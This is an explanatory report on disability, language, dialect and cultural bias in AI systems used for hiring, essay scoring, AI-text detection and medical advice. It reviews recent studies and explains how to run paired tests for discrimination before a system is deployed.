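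Suppose an applicant with cerebral palsy says, "I trained the new staff and cut waiting times", and the automatic transcript reads, "I drained the new staff and waiting times". One of the nine words is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 22%, but these errors remove both of the applicant's achievements. Developers should therefore not only count errors but also compare the final score based on the automatic transcript with the score based on one that a person has corrected.

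Speech recognition developers need recordings of people with unusual speech, and general collections contain few. The University of Illinois's Speech Accessibility Project has paid people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy to record speech for developers. More recordings should help, but two people with the same condition can sound very different, and one person's speech may change over a day, so an employer can't tell from an average error rate for "people with cerebral palsy" whether the software works for a particular applicant. Employers should let people check the transcript or type their answers. If the system also scores pitch or pauses, even a perfect transcript won't prevent an unfair score, and the employer should switch that scoring off unless the job requires it.

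### Health records that leave out disability

A hospital can't calculate how often a system misses disease in disabled patients if its records don't show who is disabled. *The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity* (Dalal, Teodoro and Rivas Velarde, 2026) reports that some health records omit disability status and others define it in different ways. A survey may record whether people have difficulty walking, while a social-care database lists those who qualify for a service. Large datasets also tend to under-represent people who live in institutions or have complex communication needs. The gap is wider in low- and middle-income countries, where fewer than a third of 1,297 datasets from 133 countries included questions about disability.

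These gaps matter because disabled people often need more care. Emeto reports that heart disease and stroke are about three to four times as common among people with disabilities, yet clinical trials often exclude them without a scientific reason. The type and severity of disability also matter, and a risk model that records only whether a patient is disabled would not account for them. In one study, the rate of new cardiovascular disease was 14% higher than usual among people with borderline or mild intellectual disability and 91% higher among those with severe or profound disability.

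The recorded diagnosis may be wrong as well. Doctors sometimes attribute a new symptom to a patient's disability and overlook another illness, a mistake called diagnostic overshadowing. If a doctor puts a patient's breathlessness down to her disability and never orders a heart test, her record will show no heart disease even if she has it. Such errors then enter both the training and the evaluation data.

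Researchers can look for disability in doctors' notes by searching for words such as "wheelchair". This finds some people with mobility impairments, but it misses many with pain or fatigue and depends on what the doctor chose to write down. Emeto recommends recording disability in a standard form that covers how a person functions as well as their diagnosis, and reporting a model's performance separately for disabled patients.

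Disabled people should also help choose what a healthcare AI system predicts. Dalal and colleagues give the example of a rehabilitation algorithm that counts walking again as success. A patient may care more about returning to work, which she could do in a wheelchair if the workplace were accessible.

### Pay disabled people to design and test the system

Kameswaran and colleagues recommend involving disabled people from defining the problem through to deployment, and letting disability communities lead audits. Early involvement can prevent mistakes that are hard to fix later. For example, a blind tester who joins at the start can ask why the employer wants a game at all, instead of only reporting that the finished game is unusable. Participants in Luria and colleagues' study repeatedly asked that question, since written scenarios could have measured the same qualities.

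Developers should pay for this work, which requires expertise and takes time. Testers who find a serious barrier should also have a way to delay the launch. These studies show that disabled testers quickly find problems that developers have missed. None of them compared systems built with and without disabled designers, so they don't show how much fairer the results would be with disabled designers involved.

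Organising tests by barrier rather than by diagnosis makes it easier to work with small numbers of disabled people. People with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or a missing hand may all struggle with a task that requires a mouse, so a test can group them together.

| Barrier | Include as testers | Check that |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the screen | Screen-reader users and people with low vision or colour blindness | They can answer every question with their own software running |
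| Time and crowded pages | People with dyslexia, ADHD or a brain injury | Extra time, breaks and a plainer layout are available, and using them doesn't lower the score |
| Pointing and moving | People who use a keyboard, switch or voice control | They can finish without a mouse and without holding a phone |
| Hearing and speaking | Deaf people and people with atypical speech | They can follow the instructions, and the score reflects what they said or signed |
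| Facial expression and eye contact | Autistic people, blind people and people with facial differences | The score stays the same when a person reviews only the words |

A small panel can find common barriers but will miss rare ones. If a barrier affects a share q of the people a panel represents, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen testers meets it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Eight disabled testers have a 94% chance of finding a barrier that affects 30% of disabled people, but only a 34% chance of finding one that affects 5%. Raising that 34% to 95% would take 59 testers. Even a well-tested system therefore needs a way for people to report a problem and get an accommodation quickly.

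Luria and colleagues recommend that employers also follow the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for websites. Topics in the guidelines include text descriptions of images, colour contrast and using a page without a mouse. Following them would have removed several of the barriers in the studies, but an accessible page can still contain an unfair test. For example, a blind applicant may have no trouble operating a video interview but lose points for not looking at the camera.

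Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI, CAN-ASC-6.2, covers whether disabled people can use AI systems and take part in building them, and whether those systems treat them fairly. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, publishes the standard, which is voluntary unless the government adopts it in regulations. It is too new for anyone to have shown that organisations that follow it make fairer decisions.

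### Offer an equivalent route without the tool

Some barriers will remain after testing, and some people will not want software to judge them. An organisation should therefore offer another way to be assessed. In hiring, this could be a work sample or an interview with a person. A blind teacher in Kameswaran and colleagues' study liked giving a model lesson because it let her show that she could teach. Another participant did well when an employer sent the questions a week ahead and allowed five minutes between them.

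The alternative route is equivalent only if it assesses the same job-related skills, leads to the same next stage and takes about as long. If the software gives results overnight but the human interview route takes six weeks, the job may already be filled. The organisation should compare how many people pass by each route and, if it has hired enough people to compare, how well they perform in the job.

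Anyone should be able to choose the alternative to an automated test without giving a reason. If only disabled people can use it, choosing it reveals a disability, and some will risk the inaccessible test instead. Participants in Luria and colleagues' study feared revealing a disability this way, although US law generally bars employers from asking about disability before making a conditional job offer. Letting anyone choose the alternative costs more, since many non-disabled applicants may also prefer to be assessed by a person. An employer that can't afford this could first consider whether it needs the automated test. Disabled applicants can sue, but that helps few people who never learn why they were rejected.

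A human assessor isn't always fairer than an automated one. For *Automating Misrecognition*, Scully, van Toorn and Gendera (2025) held discussion groups with 24 disabled people in Australia. Participants worried that automated assessments would force varied and changeable conditions into fixed categories. But some had met officials who disbelieved or disliked them and would rather deal with a computer, which one said "can't be any worse". The experiments with human employers give this view some support. The best arrangement is to let people choose between a human and an automated assessment, and to train and check the human assessors too.

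### Decide whether to collect more disability data

Emeto and Dalal and colleagues want health services to collect more data on disability, because nobody can correct an inequality that doesn't show up in the records. The case is strong in medicine, where doctors often need to know about a disability to treat a patient properly. A hospital that records disabilities can check whether an AI system misses heart disease more often in people with intellectual disabilities, and can arrange longer appointments for them.

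Kameswaran and colleagues are more wary of calls for more diverse data, which they argue can distract from who controls the system and increase surveillance of people who already face discrimination. Their participants feared that employers would use the information against them. They particularly objected to software that tries to detect a disability from someone's face or voice, because it takes away that person's choice about whether to disclose it. The software may also make mistakes, such as labelling a non-disabled applicant as disabled.

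Removing names doesn't make small groups anonymous, and the people most useful for testing a system are often the easiest to identify. If a company publishes results by office and disability, and one office has only one deaf employee, colleagues will know whose result it is. Recordings of unusual speech are even harder to anonymize.

Organisations can often get the information they need without building a large register of diagnoses. An employer can find barriers by paying volunteers to test the system instead of collecting medical details from every applicant. It can usually arrange an accommodation such as extra time without knowing why the applicant needs it. To monitor results, it can ask applicants whether they are disabled, make answering optional, store the answers where recruiters and the screening model can't access them, and publish only figures that cover enough people to protect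 individuals' privacy. It should also count how many people start but don't finish each stage, because an inaccessible test may drive people away before they disclose a disability.

These measures leave some inequality unmeasured, because people who don't trust the employer won't answer questions about disability. Using software to guess their disabilities would fill the gap in the data but justify their distrust. An employer should accept the gap, publish the share of applicants who declined to answer, and not treat a good result among those who answered as evidence that the system works for the rest.

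## Include people of different languages, dialects and cultures

Applicants' essays and interview answers always show something of how they learned the language. For example, Korean has no word for "the", so a Korean speaker may leave it out in English. A system trained on old essay scores or on ordinary text can learn to mark people down for features like this, even if it isn't given their nationality or race.

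Whether this is unfair depends on what the organisation wants to measure. An English exam should take off marks for a missing "the", but a science test or a screen for warehouse jobs shouldn't.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that recognises non-native writers also scores their essays less accurately, in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. In one session it guessed whether each writer was a native English speaker, and in another it scored the essay from 1 to 6 without being told whether the writer was a native speaker. When the guess was right, the model's scores were on average 0.21 points further from the human scores for non-native writers than for native writers. When the guess was wrong or uncertain, that gap disappeared.

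This fits the idea that the model detects a writer's background and scores accordingly, but it doesn't prove it. The essays that are easiest to recognise as non-native probably contain the most unusual English, which could make them harder to score for other reasons. GPT-4o was also poor at identifying native speakers. It was right for about 82% of the essays, whereas labelling every writer a native speaker would have been right for 90%.

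### Essay scores by first language

The largest test of this kind used essays from TOEFL, an English exam that many universities require of foreign applicants. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) further trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 480 scored essays and had it score 12,100 others, 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages. The model gave scores from 0 to 5 in half points, but ETS, which runs the exam, has published only the band (low, medium or high) that its human markers gave each essay.

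Within every band, the model scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The average gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays.

| First language | Essays ETS rated high | Share of these the model also rated high | Agreement with ETS across all bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 673 | 86% | 77% |
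| Hindi | 642 | 80% | 78% |
| French | 460 | 79% | 76% |
| Korean | 253 | 58% | 79% |
| Chinese | 275 | 57% | 79% |
| Japanese | 188 | 52% | 79% |

The model moved almost half of the strong Japanese essays down to the medium band, so their writers could lose a university place. It also moved 52% of weak European essays up from the low band, but only 34% of weak East Asian ones. A vendor that reported only the last column would find nothing wrong, because the model agreed with ETS slightly more often on Japanese essays than on German ones.

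Gayed offers two explanations that the data can't separate. The model may react to features of East Asian writers' English that the marking guide doesn't penalise, which would be bias. Or the European essays may really be better within each band, since each band covers a range of scores. Some real difference is likely, because ETS rated 43% of the European essays high and only 22% of the East Asian ones. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, those figures imply a real gap of roughly 0.2 points within the high band, 0.1 within the medium band and almost none within the low band. Mistakes by the human markers could explain some of the remaining gap. The case for bias is therefore stronger in the lower two bands, but settling the question would require ETS's original scores or a second marking of some of the essays.

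The mix of languages in the extra training data doesn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of those essays, 56 and 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Adding more essays from a group might therefore not help here, though it can help when a system was trained on very few essays by English learners.

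Older essay-scoring software can have larger gaps in accuracy between groups of students than language models do. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with PEG, a scoring system that uses more than 800 features of the text. The 541 essays came from third and fourth graders in one US school district, and human markers had scored them from 6 to 30. PEG's scores differed from the human scores by about 0.7 points more for English learners than for other students. The three language models showed no significant difference between the two groups.

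The language models are not necessarily the better choice for English learners. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with the human markers, PEG scored 0.69 for English learners and the language models scored 0.54 to 0.67. The comparison also changed when Huang and Wilson accounted for how well each student wrote. English-learner status then explained a further 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the language models' errors, which was significant, and 0.6% of the variation in PEG's, which was not. These effects are small, and the gap between 0.6% and 0.9% is too slight to rank the systems. A school would do better to compare the size of the errors for its own English learners than to assume that either kind of software is fairer.

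### Feedback that changes with a label

Teachers also use language models to comment on drafts, and they may describe the student, hoping for more suitable advice. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested whether such descriptions change the comments. They asked four models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama, for comments to help eighth graders revise 600 persuasive essays. They then repeated the requests with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black" or "The student has a learning disability designation."

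The comments changed in ways that match common stereotypes. Students labelled as English learners got more comments about spelling, verbs and plurals, and fewer about evidence, reasoning and counterarguments. For students with a learning disability, the models used words like "easier", "shorter" and "simpler". Black students got more praise, including the word "powerful", and more suggestions to write about personal experience or leadership, but less criticism of unclear claims. The models corrected Hispanic students' English in much the same way as English learners', although their label contained no information about language. White students got more advice on argument and evidence.

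To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues picked the 20 words most typical of each label. Their share of the words in the comments rose from 4.9% to about 8.7% for English learners, from 3.3% to 6.6% for learning disability, and from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black students. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose words that were more common under each label, so the quoted comments are better evidence of what changed than these percentages.

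The study also didn't test whether students learned less. Someone new to English may well want help with verbs. The more likely harm is that a student with a weak argument is never told about it. Two students with identical essays would have no reason to suspect they had received different feedback. A teacher can reduce this risk by leaving out the label and stating the task, such as commenting on the argument and the two most frequent grammar mistakes. Removing names is also sensible, although names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

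### AI-text detectors

Schools also use software to judge whether a student or AI wrote an essay. A false positive here means that the software flags a student's own writing as AI-written.

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × sum of log p(word given the words before it)]

where p is the probability the model gave to each word. If every word had a 1 in 10 chance, the perplexity is 10, and if every word had a 1 in 50 chance, it is 50. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and use common phrases, which also lowers perplexity.

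*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese website and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity (more predictable wording) than the rest.

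The researchers then asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the vocabulary of a native speaker, and the share of essays flagged fell to 12%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, their share rose to 57%. The rise is weaker evidence than the fall, because ChatGPT really had rewritten the American essays. It had also edited the TOEFL essays, yet the detectors flagged fewer of them afterwards.

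The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age and assignment as well as first language. Most of the detectors also used GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detector company Turnitin replied that it had found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, but Turnitin was assessing its own product.

Outside researchers have since found much lower error rates for some commercial detectors. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested two detectors on applications submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT's release, when almost nobody could have used AI. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who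 had taken an English exam. GPTZero gave them free access, but they tested both products on their own data.

That result counts only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence. When Isley and colleagues included mixed and less confident results, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Applicants to a master's programme also write better English than many students, so a college shouldn't assume the same rate for beginners.

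Other detectors remain unusable. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026, *Style as a Confound*) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company, where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After a human editor had improved the English, some detectors flagged more of the manuscripts and others fewer. The study can't show bias against non-native writers because it included no native writers for comparison, and even a detector with a 100% rate might treat both groups alike by flagging everything. A 0% rate doesn't show that a detector is usable, since one that never flags anything would also achieve it.

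| Human writing | Detectors | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| 91 TOEFL essays (Liang and colleagues) | Seven from 2023 | 61% on average |
| 88 American eighth-grade essays (Liang and colleagues) | The same seven | 5% on average |
| Non-native manuscripts, 2018–2022 (Park and colleagues) | 13 publicly available | 0% to 100% |
| Master's applicants before ChatGPT (Isley and colleagues) | GPTZero and Pangram | 0.8% and 0.3% of applicants |

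The evidence on commercial detectors is still mixed. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on research abstracts and reports that their errors disproportionately affected non-native authors and some disciplines. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, found a different disparity in four open detectors, which missed more AI-generated text when it imitated the writing of under-represented groups. These three researchers work for the company that makes Grammarly, a writing assistant.

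AI detectors are harder to use fairly when a student writes an essay and then asks AI to improve the English. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. After a model polished the wording, GPTZero flagged 38% of them and Pangram 64%. The researchers didn't study multilingual writers, and the model rewrote the prose instead of only correcting grammar. Still, a college that allows language help needs to know whether the ideas are the student's own, and a detector's score doesn't show that.

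Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when a detector checks thousands of papers. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* describes how Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector after calculating that its claimed error rate of 1% would mean 750 false accusations among the university's 75,000 papers a year. It also cites a favourable study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine assignments, but with a sample that small the true error rate could still be about 2%.

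The more often a detector wrongly flags a group's essays, the less a flag shows that a student in that group used AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector catches 80 of them. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 900, about 5 of the 85 flagged students are innocent. If it wrongly flags 10%, as it might for a group whose writing it classifies poorly, 90 of the 170 flagged students are innocent. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of detection in short texts, therefore recommends calibrating and testing detectors separately for non-native writers, and not basing a decision about anyone on a short-text detector alone.

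Some universities have done that anyway. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem) describes a student in England who told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google because they were writing in a second language. The panel took this as an admission that they had paraphrased with AI. The higher education ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

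If a college stops using a detector, its staff may still suspect that some essays are AI-written. When Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, the officers identified AI-written ones better than chance but much less accurately than commercial detectors do, and they gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written. A college that relies on staff intuition may therefore treat foreign students no better than one that uses a detector. Drafts and a conversation with the student about the essay are better evidence than either, provided the conversation tests how well the student understands the work rather than how fluently they speak.

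### Dialect and accent in hiring

Native speakers can face similar penalties. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compares how language models respond to African American English and to standard American English. The prompts never stated a speaker's race, but the models still associated speakers of African American English with negative stereotypes and matched them with less prestigious jobs. The models' answers were more favourable when the questions were directly about African Americans. Asking a model about race is therefore a poor test of whether it will treat speakers of a dialect fairly.

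*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models show dialect bias when they rate tweets one at a time, and more when they compare two. An employer could reduce the risk by having the model score each applicant separately. Tweets are very different from job applications, though, and most people avoid dialect on a résumé. The risk is probably greater in a recorded interview or a chat with a screening bot, where people speak or write more naturally.

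In a spoken interview, accent and dialect can also cause transcription errors before scoring begins. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five large technology companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Those systems are old, but employers should still compare scores from automatic and corrected transcripts, as they should for speech impairments. If a gap between dialect groups remains after correction, the dialect itself may be affecting the model's scores.

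An interview tool can be culturally biased even when its transcript is perfect. Suppose it gives points for describing personal achievements. An applicant who has learned that it is rude to boast may say "we finished the project early" when she did most of the work, and score lower than someone who says "I". Cultural differences in eye contact, long pauses and willingness to disagree with a manager can also lower scores. The employer should ask whether the job requires each thing the tool scores. Accountants, for example, rarely have to promote themselves, although a salesperson may have to promote a product confidently. Telling every applicant what the tool looks for also helps those who don't know the local customs well enough to guess.

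### Categories that do not transfer

An audit that uses American names and racial categories can miss the groups that matter elsewhere. In India, caste, an inherited social rank, affects who gets jobs and schooling. The constitution forbids caste discrimination, and about a sixth of the population belongs to the Scheduled Castes, the official term for groups that others once treated as untouchable. US statistics count all Indian applicants as Asian, so an audit by race could miss a hiring tool that rejects people from the Scheduled Castes far more often than other Indians.

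A surname, home village or scholarship on a résumé can reveal a person's caste. Surnames are unreliable because some are common to several castes and some families have changed theirs to avoid discrimination. An auditor therefore needs people who know the region to choose the names for a paired test, and should also use other clues. Broad categories also cause problems outside India. In Gayed's results, an average for "Asian" writers would have combined Hindi speakers, whom the model scored well above the norm for their band, with Korean speakers, whom it scored well below.

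Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, chose patient categories suited to China when they tested three Chinese language models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. In 19 medical cases, they varied the patient's sex, income, education, health insurance and ethnicity (Han majority or minority). They repeated every combination 25 times and collected 45,600 answers.

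In 11 of the 19 cases, changing at least one trait significantly changed how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts considered most likely. Sex made a difference in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, education in three and insurance in two. Most of these changes did not consistently favour any group. The pattern was clearer for referrals to another hospital, which the models made more often for patients who were from a minority, poor or uninsured. A referral can lead to better care, but Liu and colleagues point out that it may also amount to refusing treatment. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed the differences by income and insurance.

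The models also erred in opposite directions when asked to invent patients with high blood pressure. Ethnic minorities made up 20% of Qwen's patients and none of Baichuan's, compared with about 10% of real patients. If a hospital applied a correction for Baichuan's bias to Qwen, it would make Qwen's bias worse.

Even these categories are rough, because China officially recognises 55 minorities and a single "minority" group can hide large differences between them. The study also left out household registration, which ties many public services to a person's home area and can disadvantage migrants from the countryside. The diagnostic cases and the experts' rankings came from an American medical journal, so the study adapted the patient details to China more than the medical content.

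### Test in the language people use

An evaluation for a new country should start by finding out what counts as harm there. The main worry may be that hospitals turn away uninsured patients in one country, and that employers infer religion from surnames in another. Developers can ask the people the system will assess, and those who handle their complaints, how unfair treatment usually happens and which details reveal a person's background. They should use the answers to decide which groups to compare and which mistakes to count.

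Speakers of each language should write its test cases, because a test translated from English mostly contains what an English speaker thought to ask. Changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" suggests a change of race to an American reader, but to a Hindi reader both names suggest a foreigner. A Punjabi speaker may describe distress as a "sinking heart", which a literal translation can turn into a cardiac symptom. A translated test would probably never include the phrase, so developers wouldn't learn how the system handles it. Translation is cheaper and lets developers compare the same question across languages, so they can keep some translated cases and have local writers produce the rest.

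Native speakers should also judge the results, without seeing the system's score first. At least two people should rate each answer so that developers can see where raters disagree. Some tasks also require subject knowledge, such as checking medical advice in Bengali, which takes someone who knows both Bengali and medicine. Native speakers can be prejudiced against other dialects of their language, so a panel of only standard-dialect speakers may reproduce the bias it is meant to find. Including dialect speakers, and asking raters to score some answers in both standard and dialect versions with the same content, can expose this bias.

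Developers should report results for each language separately. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients use English and 10% use Bengali. If the system is right 95% of the time for the English users but only 60% of the time for the Bengali users, its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which hides the poor results in Bengali. Developers should also state how many cases each figure is based on and which dialects those cases covered. They should list the untested languages too, because a language model will usually produce fluent answers in them, and staff may assume those answers are correct.

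### Who may speak for a culture

Developers often consult whoever is easiest to reach, such as a national organisation or a colleague who grew up in the country where the system will be used. These people tend to be educated, urban and comfortable in English. An Indian engineer from a privileged caste may believe that caste no longer matters at work. Someone who left the country twenty years ago may not know how young people there speak now.

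Native speakers can usually settle questions of fact, such as what a phrase means or whether a surname suggests a religion. But people within a culture disagree about questions of value, such as whether modesty should count in a candidate's favor in an interview, so no native speaker can answer these for everyone. Developers should recruit native speakers from several regions, classes and age groups, pay them, and record their disagreements instead of averaging their answers.

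When people disagree about whether something is harmful, the views of those who would suffer the harm should carry the most weight. If developers ask only community leaders about a tool that screens women for jobs, they could build the leaders' views into it. But no panel can consent to discrimination on other people's behalf. Even if most of its members think a married woman shouldn't travel for work, the employer has no good reason to score married women lower.

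## Test the system for discrimination before it is used

Before launch, an employer can rarely compare error rates between groups, but it can run a paired test. In this test, the employer gives the system two cases that differ only in a group trait and compares the decisions. If everything else is identical, a consistent difference must come from that trait. Researchers have tested human employers this way for more than twenty years, and software is easier to test because they can run thousands of invented applications through it.

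### How to run a paired test

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models with a method suited to most systems that judge people one at a time.

1. Build realistic cases. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 entry-level US job postings and wrote four candidate profiles for each, with schools and past employers that suited the area and industry.

2. Make two versions of each case that differ in one trait. They gave one version a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and kept sex, age, education and work history the same. This produced 24,024 pairs.

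3. Run each version separately, with the instruction and settings that the organisation will use. Here, the instruction told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

4. Count the pairs in which the two versions got different answers. Call the number in which only the White name got a "yes" b, and the number in which only the Black name did c. The other pairs don't favour either group.

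5. Estimate the gap and its margin of error. For n pairs,

gap = (b − c)/n

margin = 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, with a margin of error of 0.30 points. The two versions got the same answer in 94% of pairs.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference between b and c:

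χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and here it is about 186.

Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, but the four pairs for one job posting may resemble each other. Gao and colleagues therefore drew whole postings at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The resulting interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same as the simple formula gives. A tester with 20 postings and 1,000 pairs for each couldn't assume that the two methods would agree.

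The number of pairs needed depends on how small a gap the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester needs roughly

n = 7.8 × (share of pairs decided differently)/gap²

If 5.8% of pairs get different answers, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, a test needs about 1,000 pairs to detect a gap of 2.12 percentage points and about 18,000 to detect a gap of 0.5 points.

It also helps to test a version of each case with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. Testers who compared only the named versions could have missed this.

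### Small gaps, mostly in the other direction

Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had the largest gap, while Meta's larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

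Running 14 separate tests could easily produce a significant result by chance, so Gao and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05 divided by 14. Under that threshold, two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names, those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant.

They describe the results as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so the start of that trend is uncertain. The direction of the newer results is more convincing because Wang and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions favoured women and Black candidates, though not disabled ones. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair.

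The test was also simpler than real screening because the models saw the employer, job title, location and date of each posting, but no list of requirements. A gap in percentage points also doesn't show how much a group's chances fall in relative terms. If 10% of applicants with White names get an interview, a gap of 2.12 points means an impact ratio of 0.79. If 80% do, the ratio is 0.97. A tester should report both the gap and the selection rates.

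### Why an earlier test strongly favoured White names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) got a very different result in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, which tested three embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. An employer can use the numbers to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The researchers added 80 names to real résumés and ranked them for jobs in nine occupations. Among the top 10% of candidates, the models significantly favored White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%.

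The difference in study design probably explains part of the contrast with Gao and colleagues' results. An embedding model gives each résumé a precise score, so a name that changes the score very slightly can still reorder a list of otherwise identical résumés. Such a slight change would alter a yes-or-no answer only if the candidate was already close to the cutoff. The 85.1% is a share of tests, not of applicants, and a slight preference counts the same as an extreme one. Wilson and Caliskan also found that résumé length and how common the name was affected selection, so race may not account for the whole effect of a name.

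Two years later, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to measure how large the differences were. For one of the models, GritLM, it compared White men with Black men when an employer selects the top 50 candidates. The impact ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1. It was below 0.8 in 55% of screenings and below 0.666 in 21%. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the model appears to discriminate in most screenings or in about a fifth of them.

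Chance alone can push the ratio below 0.8, because it always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, whichever group is ahead. If an employer filled the 50 places by lottery from equal numbers of White and Black men, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 about a third of the time with a pool of 100 candidates, and nearly half the time with a very large pool. The 55% is therefore weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks, and the ratio doesn't show which group was selected less often. The original tests are better evidence that the models preferred White names, while the new analysis is better evidence that the disparity varies greatly between jobs.

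Wilson and colleagues reviewed 28 sets of results from earlier research on fairness in hiring tools. Of these, 21 gave a single figure with no indication of how much it might vary.

A vendor could use an embedding model to shortlist candidates and a chat model to score those who remain. A paired test of the chat model alone would miss any bias in the first stage, so the employer should test each stage as well as the final result.

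### Bias or good medicine?

Hospitals can run a paired test by changing a patient's background while keeping the clinical details the same. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which Omar and colleagues did this with nine language models, using 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. They also recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQ+ patients about six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou notes that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported such differences.

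A medical AI system can give different answers for different patients without being biased. A doctor may need to rule out pregnancy before ordering a CT scan, and the same lump is more worrying in a 70-year-old than in a 20-year-old. But income doesn't change whether a patient with a head injury needs a scan, although it may affect whether they can pay for one.

Omar and colleagues compared the models' answers with doctors' judgments and with each model's answer when the case gave no patient background, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). The second comparison shows how the background changed the answer, and the doctors' judgments help show which answer was right. Suppose a model orders scans for 60% of rich patients and 40% of poor ones. If doctors would have scanned 40% of each group, the model is giving rich patients unnecessary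 scans and should order fewer for them. If doctors would have scanned 60%, it is denying poor patients scans they need and should order more.

Another approach is to choose cases in which the trait should hardly matter. Liu and colleagues tested Chinese models with complaints such as headache, cough and chest pain, which they chose because these had little or no connection with the patient's background. A difference in the system's answers is harder to justify in such cases, but it doesn't prove discrimination. Heart disease is more common in some groups than in others, so a patient's sex could reasonably affect how a doctor ranks the possible causes of chest pain.

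Before seeing any results, specialists at a hospital should write down whether each patient trait, such as sex, should change the decision in each case, and why. If they expect no change, a consistent difference is evidence of bias. If they expect a change, the hospital can check whether the model changes its answer by about the right amount. This would catch a model that gives men and women identical advice about a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy, which a test that only looks for differences would miss.

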